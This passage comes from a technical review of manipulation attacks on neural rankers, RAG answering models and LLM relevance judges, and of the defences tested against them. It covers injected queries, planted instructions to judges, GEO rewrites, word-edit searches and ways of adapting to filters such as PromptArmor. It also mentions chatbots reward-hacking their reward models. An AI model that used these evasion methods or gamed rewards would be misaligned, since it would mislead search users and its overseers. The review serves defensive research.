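Prompted language models have also done badly at detecting fluent manipulated text. In *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write misleading documents about medical treatments, then asked GPT-4o whether each one was adversarial. It did not flag 82.9% of the documents written with their most effective method for one set of health questions, and 94.3% for another.

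These pass rates probably overstate how often detection fails. Only 67.9% of the documents in the first set and 85.2% in the second took the intended false position, so some of those that passed may have been harmless. GPT-4o is also old by late 2026 standards, and a newer model might recognise more of the false medical claims. But checking facts doesn't help against an accurate page written to outrank better ones.

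### Machine authorship is a different question

Liu and colleagues suggest trying detectors of machine-written text on their edited documents. Such a detector could show that a language model probably wrote a text, but that is weak evidence of manipulation, since a hotel owner might ask a chatbot to tidy up an honest description. The detector would also miss a spammer who pastes a query into a human-written passage, because that involves no machine-written text.

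Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would be a poor filter for manipulation. Suppose that 40% of new pages are machine-written and 1% are manipulated, all of them by machine. Out of 10,000 pages, the detector would flag 4,000, of which only 100 (2.5%) would be manipulated.

Detection is harder in practice because many manipulated documents mix human-written and machine-written text. CRAFT adds one sentence to a passage that a person may have written, and the GPT-3.5 attack changes at most a few dozen words in a long document. An attacker can also have a second model paraphrase the text, which changes the word choices an authorship detector relies on but keeps the planted claim.

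Detecting manipulation can also be confused with detecting machine-written text by accident. Chen and colleagues modelled their trained classifiers on work on detecting machine-written text. In their data, a language model wrote all of the linking sentences, while the originals were ordinary web passages. A classifier could therefore have done well by recognising the model's style, without learning anything about manipulation. If so, it would also flag honest pages written with the same model.

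Authorship detection may still have other uses. For instance, a search company that wanted to correct its ranker's preference for machine-written text could use detection to measure that preference, without removing any pages.

### Screening optimised pages

In September 2026, Li and colleagues built GEO Defender, a defence against pages rewritten for generative engine optimisation. One part lowers the rank of rewritten pages, and the other guides the answering model.

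For the ranking part, they kept a small Qwen3 reranker fixed and trained an add-on that adjusts its scores. The training examples contain an honest page, a rewritten version of it, and another honest page on the same query. If π₀ is the share of the ranking probability that the original reranker gives a page and π is the share it gets with the add-on, the adjustment is

$$r(q,d)=\log\frac{\pi(d\mid q)}{\pi_0(d\mid q)}$$

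Training makes *r* higher for each honest page than for the rewritten one. It also penalises differences in *r* between the two honest pages, so they tend to stay in their original order.

The other part is a list of written rules about which sources to trust. A language model compares cases where the defence worked with cases where it failed, then adds, changes or removes rules. The answering model receives the finished list with every question.

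Li and colleagues built the defence from just 36 examples of three rewriting methods. They tested it on 616 cases covering those three methods and four others. Each case has nine honest pages and one rewritten page, and the answering model receives the top five. An attack succeeds if the answer uses the rewritten page as a source. The last column compares how much the answers use honest pages with how much answers to the same questions used them before any page was rewritten.

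| Defence | Attack success (%) | Use of honest pages (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.3 | 87.8 |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0 | 87.7 |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 47.0 | 83.3 |
| GEO Defender | 6.2 | 94.1 |

These are averages over five answering models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the success rate stayed below 8% for each. With GPT-5.5, the add-on alone reduced attack success from 45.5% to 10.1%, the rules alone reduced it to 10.4%, and the two together reduced it to 5.0%. The rules alone also cut the use of honest pages to 78%, while the add-on alone raised it to 99%. The add-on therefore seems to provide most of the protection without making the answering model use fewer honest pages.

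The result on unseen rewriting methods is much better than Chen and colleagues' results on unseen attacks. The seven methods may have more in common than the attacks do, since all of them target the features that answering models favour.

But an "attack" in this test is a factually faithful rewrite of a real page, and many site owners would make the same rewrite for honest reasons. The main results don't include how often the answers used these pages before the rewriting. In SAGEO Arena, half of the unedited pages were cited, so a rate of 50% with no defence may partly reflect the quality of the original pages. If so, a defence that cuts the rate to 6% probably removes more than the advantage gained by rewriting. A hotel owner who hired a GEO firm to present true facts more clearly could almost disappear from the answers.

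The test also doesn't measure the effect on honest pages whose authors naturally write in this style. The figure for honest pages is an average over all the other pages in each list, so the few that resemble a GEO rewrite could lose heavily without changing it much.

### Attackers who adapt

All the detectors described above were tested against attackers who did not try to evade them. In July 2026, Vo and colleagues tested PromptArmor against attackers who did. This filter uses a language model to find and remove planted text before an LLM judge grades the passage.

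The standard filter removed instructions to the judge in all eight languages that Vo and colleagues tried. It usually left pasted queries in place because the model didn't classify them as an attack. When told to look for queries too, the filter removed nearly all of them. Vo and colleagues then tried to get past it with reworded queries and with natural-looking text irrelevant to the query. The table gives the percentage of passages whose relevance the judge overrated when the added text was in English.

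| Added text | GPT-OSS-20B: before / after filtering | Qwen3-32B: before / after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22 / – | 26 / – |
| The query | 27 / 21 | 38 / 29 |
| Instructions to the judge | 69 / 25 | 54 / 30 |
| Reworded query | – / 23 | – / 32 |
| Natural-looking irrelevant text | – / 24 | – / 35 |

Vo and colleagues conclude that attackers can easily adapt to the filter. The Qwen3 results support this, since irrelevant text left the error rate 9 points above normal, but for GPT-OSS the difference was only 1 or 2 points. The normal rate is also unclear, because the paper elsewhere gives error rates of 19% and 23% for untouched passages. In the other seven languages, the error rate after filtering was at most one point higher with reworded queries than with the original query, and often lower.

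The filter also sometimes removed or changed legitimate content in passages that contained no planted text. GPT-OSS underrated 4–8% of passages after filtering, compared with 3% of unfiltered ones.

Vo and colleagues tried only two new tactics and didn't let an attacker learn from the filter's decisions. A determined attacker would write many versions and keep one that the filter passed. If a filter had a 95% chance of catching each version, independently of the others, an attacker with 30 versions would have a 79% chance of getting at least one through. Outcomes for versions of the same text are probably correlated, so the real figure could be lower. But an attacker who can download the detector can test thousands of versions at no risk, and could train a model to evade it, much as CRAFT trains a model on a ranker's output.

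## Retraining rankers and editing them from inside

A filter removes some manipulated texts, but those that get past it fool the ranker as easily as before. Developers can instead repair the ranker by training it on manipulated examples, changing how it processes a passage, or editing its internal values. A repair is useful only if it makes manipulation harder without making ordinary search results much worse, and several of the experiments below measured only one of these effects.

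### A penalty for rising scores

Tamber and colleagues trained their small Qwen3 reranker on manipulated passages, a method called adversarial training. Standard training uses one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones per query, and rewards the model for scoring the relevant one highest. The researchers added a second term to the loss. For a training passage *d*, the software makes a manipulated copy *d′*, and the loss becomes

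$$L=L_{\text{rank}}+w\cdot\max\bigl(0,\;s(q,d')-s(q,d)\bigr)^2$$

where *s* is the reranker's score. The penalty is zero as long as the copy scores no higher than the original. A copy that scores half a point higher costs 0.25*w*, and one that scores two points higher costs 4*w*, so training works hardest against the biggest jumps. The weight *w* sets how much resistance to manipulation counts relative to ranking.

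For query injection, however, the software pastes the query only into irrelevant passages, and the penalty applies only if such a passage then outscores the relevant one.

Training on both kinds of injection nearly eliminated their effects. Pasting the query into a passage that TREC assessors had graded 0 moved the passage to first place in 3.08% of trials before the training and 0.03% after it. Adding an off-topic sentence to a grade 3 passage raised its score in 21.1% of trials before and 0.20% after. The test sentences didn't appear in the training data, and in some trials a language model had worked the insertion into the surrounding text.

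Average ranking quality over 12 collections rose slightly, from 61.5 to 61.9 NDCG@10, with most of the gain coming from CLIMATE-FEVER. On DL19 and DL20, which contain ordinary web searches, it fell by about one point. With a larger *w*, it fell by 4 points on DL20, so developers would need to test *w* on their own queries.

The tests could still miss some successful attacks. The penalty doesn't require an off-topic sentence to lower a passage's score, and the tests counted only rises in score. But someone who adds an advertisement to a copy of a good answer may only need the copy to stay near the top. Similarly, a pasted query could lift an irrelevant passage from 90th place to second without any penalty. The tests would miss this because they counted only passages that reached first place, but a RAG system that reads five passages would still read that one.

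Tamber and colleagues also tested their attacks only on DL19 and DL20, where pasting the query into a passage rarely moves it to first place anyway. In earlier tests by Tamber and Lin, the same trick put random passages first in at least 75% of trials on some specialist collections. We don't know whether the repair works on those collections.

### Edits to individual words

An attacker can also change a passage word by word, and Tamber and colleagues tested three ways to do it. The first inserts, deletes or swaps characters and words. The second uses the model's gradients to find tokens that raise the score. The third has a language model suggest replacements that fit the context, so the text stays fairly readable.

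For each attack, a program kept the 16 best versions of a passage, made 16 variants of each, scored them all, and repeated this up to 512 times. It started from three grade 0 passages per query and succeeded if one of its versions ranked first. The program ran separately against each retrained model, so it could search for any weaknesses the training had left.

In the table, the first three results columns give the success rate in per cent and the average number of steps, counting each failure as 512 steps. The next two give success rates in per cent.

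| Trained against | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps that fit the context | Off-topic sentence | Pasted query | NDCG@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94.2 / 122 | 97.9 / 62 | 93.8 / 88 | 21.1 | 3.08 | 61.5 |
| Character and word edits | 75.6 / 270 | 95.2 / 106 | 90.7 / 115 | 23.0 | 3.05 | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2 / 202 | 88.3 / 178 | 91.4 / 111 | 21.8 | 2.96 | 61.5 |
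| Shifted token vectors | 91.1 / 168 | 97.6 / 76 | 94.9 / 91 | 20.1 | 3.29 | 62.2 |
| Both kinds of injection | 96.2 / 112 | 100 / 52 | 95.9 / 83 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 61.9 |
| All of these combined | 80.8 / 273 | 94.5 / 151 | 92.4 / 116 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 62.4 |

("Shifted token vectors" means that the software nudges the tokens' vectors during training in the direction that hurts the ranking most.)

Training against injections gave no protection against word edits, and most word-edit attacks needed slightly fewer steps afterwards. Training against word edits didn't help much with injections. Tamber and colleagues also tried training the reranker to give paraphrases similar scores, which made little difference to any attack.

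Improving a reranker's ranking quality doesn't necessarily make it harder to game. The strongest setting of the shifted-vector method gave the highest NDCG@10 of any reranker in the study, 62.8, but it also raised the success rate of pasted queries from 3.08% to 4.86%.

The combined training kept nearly all of the protection against injection and more than doubled the steps needed for two of the word-edit attacks. For swaps that fit the context, the increase was only 1.3 times. Gradient-guided swaps still succeeded in 94.5% of cases.

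The program could change any amount of the passage, so that figure is less serious than it sounds. I estimate from the table that successful context-fitting swaps took about 83 steps against the combined model, while an average MS MARCO passage has only 58 words.

An attack on that scale effectively rewrites the text. In one example, the query asks whether caffeine is a narcotic and the passage is about trees. After 128 swaps, the second half of the passage is broken English about coffee poisoning, which is closer to the query's subject. An attacker who can replace every word can write a relevant passage, so no ranker could resist unlimited rewriting. The number of steps an attack needs is therefore a better measure of resistance than the success rate.

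Testing a repair against a weak attack can make it look much better than it is. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a dense retriever trained heavily to resist character and word edits. An attack limited to 128 steps and 64 versions per step succeeded in 72% of cases before the training and 9% after. With 512 steps and 256 versions per step, it succeeded in nearly 100% of cases before and 78% after. The larger attack can score up to about 131,000 versions of one passage, which is unrealistic against a live search engine but easy with a downloaded copy of the model.

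Dense retrievers also gained less from injection training than the reranker did. Training reduced the share of trials in which off-topic sentences raised the retriever's scores from 31.2% to 10.2%, and the success rate of pasted queries from 4.31% to 1.70%. The smaller gain may be partly because a retriever processes the query and the passage separately.

### The same training on reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. This allows reward hacking, in which the chatbot learns to exploit the reward model, as the TikTok query rewriter learned to exploit a relevance model.

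Tamber and colleagues applied the combined training to reward models built on Llama. It cut the success rate of gradient-guided swaps against the 3-billion-parameter model from 95% to 65%, a much larger drop than for the reranker. Injection training alone also made word edits harder, which it had not done for rerankers. How well training against one attack protects against another therefore seems to depend on the model's task or size.

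They then trained 8-billion-parameter chatbots with the ordinary reward models and the more robust retrained ones, and had Gemini 3 Flash compare the answers. With one setting, Gemini preferred the chatbot trained with the more robust model in 46.1% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary model in 39.9%, with the rest tied. The chatbots trained with the more robust models also drifted less from their original word choices.

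This fits the claim that robust training reduced reward hacking, although the researchers inferred the reduction from these two results and didn't count instances of hacking. The retrained reward model was also slightly more accurate on standard tests (67.8% against 66.9%), which could explain some of the preference. But a version with stronger robust training was barely more accurate than the original (67.1%), and its chatbot did about as well, so robustness itself probably helped. A relevance model with the same training might make a better reward for a query rewriter, but Tamber and colleagues didn't test that.

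### Hiding words at random

Adversarial training offers no assurance against attacks that nobody has tried. Certified robustness aims to provide that assurance by proving that no change of a certain kind and size can alter the result.

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes many copies of a passage and hides a random selection of words in each. The ranker scores every copy, and the passage's score is the average. When the system compares two documents, it in effect takes a vote among the copies on which is more relevant. If an attacker has changed only a few words, many copies will hide all the changed words and get the same scores as they would have without the attack.

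Suppose a passage has *T* words, the attacker replaces *R* of them, and each copy leaves *k* words visible. The share of copies that show at least one replaced word is

$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

For a 58-word passage with three replaced words, this share is 98% when the system hides 30% of the words, 79% at 60%, and 28% at 90%. Strong protection therefore requires hiding most of the text.

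Only the copies that show a replaced word can gain score. The attack can raise the passage's score by at most βΔ, where β is the average score of those copies on a scale from 0 to 1. If the tenth-ranked document outscores the eleventh by more than βΔ, the replacements can't move the eleventh into the top ten.

Liu and colleagues report certifying more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of a document's words. This may not be a real guarantee, for two reasons.

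One is the estimate of β. An attacker would choose words that make β as high as possible, so a strict guarantee has to assume that it could reach 1. In the 58-word example, if an attacker replaces 17 words, at least one replacement remains visible in 89% of copies, even when the system hides 90% of the text. The tenth document would then need to lead the eleventh by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, which must be very rare. Liu and colleagues instead estimate β by sampling positions that an attacker might change, without searching for the most effective replacement words, so their estimate describes typical attacks better than the worst one.

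The other problem is that the published formula for the bound divides βΔ by the number of possible maskings. This appears to be a mistake, because Δ already accounts for the probability of each masking. With six visible words out of 58, there are about 40 million maskings, so the bound would be almost zero and nearly any lead would count as certified. If the experiments used this formula, the certified figures are too high.

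Even a correct version would cover only replacements that leave every other word in its place. Pasting a query at the start shifts all the later words, so nearly the whole passage counts as changed when compared position by position.

### Masking against real attacks

The method can still be useful without a proof. Liu and colleagues tested it on DL19 with four published attacks, each limited to about 5% of the text. The table gives attack success at the top-ten boundary in per cent. (The paper's captions label these figures as defence success, but its discussion treats them as attack success.)

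| BERT reranker | Query words at the start | Optimised text at the start | Fluent trigger phrase (PAT) | Synonym swaps (PRADA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 92.9 | 51.2 | 29.3 | 78.6 |
| Adversarial training on PAT | 57.1 | 43.9 | 26.8 | 31.0 |
| 30% of words hidden | 64.3 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 38.1 |
| 60% of words hidden | 33.3 | 22.0 | 14.6 | 33.3 |
| 90% of words hidden | 11.9 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 23.8 |

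Masking 60% of the words cut the success rate of attacks that add query words by almost two-thirds. Each figure seems to come from only about 42 trials, so a single trial changes it by more than two percentage points, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. Adversarial training worked better than light masking against added query words and synonym swaps, so masking isn't always the stronger defence.

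Masking had little effect on ranking quality for ordinary searches. NDCG@10 on DL19 was 71.2 without masking, 71.7 with 30% of the words masked and 71.5 with 60%. A measure of how high the first relevant passage ranks fell from 85.7 to 84.5 and then 83.6. An older certified method, CertDR, lowered NDCG@10 to 66.1 and requires the defender to know which synonyms the attacker will use.

Hiding 90% of the words, which leaves about six visible in a typical passage, gave the best protection. Liu and colleagues report exact scores for ordinary searches only at the two lower rates. Some of the protection at 90% could come from the ranker responding less to any change in the text, including an honest improvement.

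The larger drawback is computing time. Liu and colleagues found little difference in ranking quality between averaging 50, 100 and 200 copies, but even with 50, reranking a hundred passages takes 5,000 runs of the network instead of 100. They argue that this is practical because the model is small and the copies can run in parallel, but it would be much harder to justify with a large language model.

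### Choosing different wrong passages

Source bias, the preference for machine-written text, needs different repairs because it seems to come largely from the training labels. Huang and colleagues tried to weaken it by changing which wrong passages a dense retriever trains on. They used passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries. These are about as polished as the right passages, so the retriever should learn little preference for polish.

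In the table, a negative bias favours machine-written text, and both measures are averages over 14 datasets.

| Wrong passages in training | Bias | NDCG@5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other queries' relevant passages, whichever are in the same training batch | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Other queries' relevant passages, best BM25 match | −0.023 | 0.478 |
| Same training batch, plus a hard example from the whole collection | −0.097 | 0.493 |
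| Only a hard example from the whole collection | −0.109 | 0.487 |

Hard examples are passages that a search ranks highly for the query but that nobody has marked as relevant. Training on them usually improves a retriever. The bias depended on the pool they came from rather than on their difficulty. In the second row, the wrong passages were also hard to tell from the right one, yet the bias stayed low.

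The average loss in ranking quality is about 4%, but it varies widely. On MS MARCO's own test queries, most of which have a single passage marked relevant, quality did not fall. On DL19 and DL20, which use the same collection with much more thorough labels, NDCG@5 fell by 8–9%. Those two sets have fewer than a hundred queries between them, but the difference suggests that sparse labels can hide the loss in quality a repair causes.

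### Removing one direction

Retraining isn't always possible, so Huang and colleagues also tried to correct finished retrievers. They took 1,100 pairs of human passages and machine rewrites, subtracted the human passage's vector from the machine one's, and averaged the differences. This gives a direction *n*, scaled to length 1, that points from human text towards machine text. They then removed that direction from every passage vector *v*:

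$$v'=v-(v\cdot n)\,n$$

The pairs always came from datasets other than the one being tested. Across five datasets, the average remaining bias was 10% of the original for ANCE, 48% for RetroMAE, 52% for coCondenser, 65% for TAS-B and 67% for DRAGON.

Over all 14 datasets, only 13% of ANCE's average bias remained, but this overstates the improvement because preferences for human and machine text cancel out in the average. On SciFact, for instance, ANCE went from a slight preference for machine text (−0.025) to a stronger one for human text (+0.095). If the direction of the preference is ignored, about 39% of the bias remained.

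Removing a single direction can't eliminate the whole effect, because rewriting shifts different passages in different ways. In one collection, the average cosine similarity between an individual rewrite's shift and the common direction was only 0.15, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For one passage it was −0.22, so its shift pointed slightly away from the common direction. Huang and colleagues suggest removing several directions at once.

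The correction also worked on text from another language model. When the rewrites came from Qwen3-32B instead of Llama 2, it reduced the bias in 23 of 25 combinations of retriever and dataset. It also left less bias on average than Wang and colleagues' earlier perplexity-based correction (51% against 65%), but nearly all of that advantage came from ANCE and coCondenser. The two methods were about equal on the other three retrievers.

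Huang and colleagues didn't report ranking quality after the removal. This gap matters because they had found that the same direction partly matches the one separating marked passages from unmarked ones, so removing it could also discard some information about relevance. The method also needs a separate vector for each passage, so it doesn't carry over directly to a cross-encoder.

### Editing word rarity or the matching heads

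The circuit in MiniLM offers more specific targets for editing. Lu and colleagues traced the effect of a repeated query word to 13 matching heads and found that the model stores word rarity in its embedding matrix. They suggest developers could use such findings to edit a model, either to control how much a term counts or to reduce bias. They didn't test any edit as a defence, but their results give some idea of how one would affect ordinary queries.

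Switching off the matching heads would almost certainly do too much damage. When Lu and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with average values, scores fell sharply, and the gap between passages with a repeated query word and those with a related word shrank from about seven points to 0.2. The ranker uses the same heads to connect a legitimate passage about Sauron to a question about him, so the edit would remove useful evidence along with the exploit.

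A milder edit might reduce only the effect of the second and later copies of a pasted query. Even if this worked perfectly, it would solve only part of the problem, because one copy was already about half as effective as three on MiniLM.

Editing word rarity is more precise, because a developer can change the value for one token. But that value applies to every query and passage. If spammers overused "beach" and a developer made the word count for less, legitimate beach hotels would lose score too, and the ranker would give more weight to the other words in a search for "family hotel near the beach". Spammers could also switch to "seaside", because the heads that match identical words also respond to related ones. The effects aren't fully predictable, since the score sometimes moved the wrong way when Lu and colleagues changed the stored values.

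Neither Lu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested their edited models against an attacker who could adapt to the edits. A fair test would let the attacker search for texts that beat the edited model, as Tamber and colleagues did for word edits, and would also measure ranking quality on ordinary queries.

### The repairs compared

| Repair | Tested on | Tested against | Main result | Cost | Could the attacker adapt? |
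| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injection training | Qwen3 reranker | Pasted queries, off-topic sentences | Success fell to 0.03% and 0.20% | None on average, about a point on web searches | No |
| Combined training | Qwen3 reranker | Injections and word edits | Word edits took 1.3–2.4 times as many steps | 40 hours on four high-end chips, no average loss in quality | Yes, for word edits |
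| Random masking, 60% | BERT reranker | Four published attacks | Success of added query words fell from 93% to 33% | At least 50 runs per passage | No |
| Different wrong passages | BERT retrievers | Machine rewrites | Bias fell from −0.097 to −0.023 | About 4% of ranking quality | No attacker |
| Removing one direction | Five dense retrievers | Machine rewrites | 10–67% of the bias remained | Ranking quality not reported | No attacker |
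| Editing rarity or matching heads | MiniLM | No attack | Changed how much words count | Probably high for honest queries | No attacker |

Injection training has the best trade-off between benefits and drawbacks, and a developer who already trains a reranker could add it fairly easily. It should be combined with the other methods, since the combination kept almost all the benefit and also made word edits harder. None of these repairs would help much against a coherent passage that answers the question falsely, because such a passage can score well without exploiting a surface cue.
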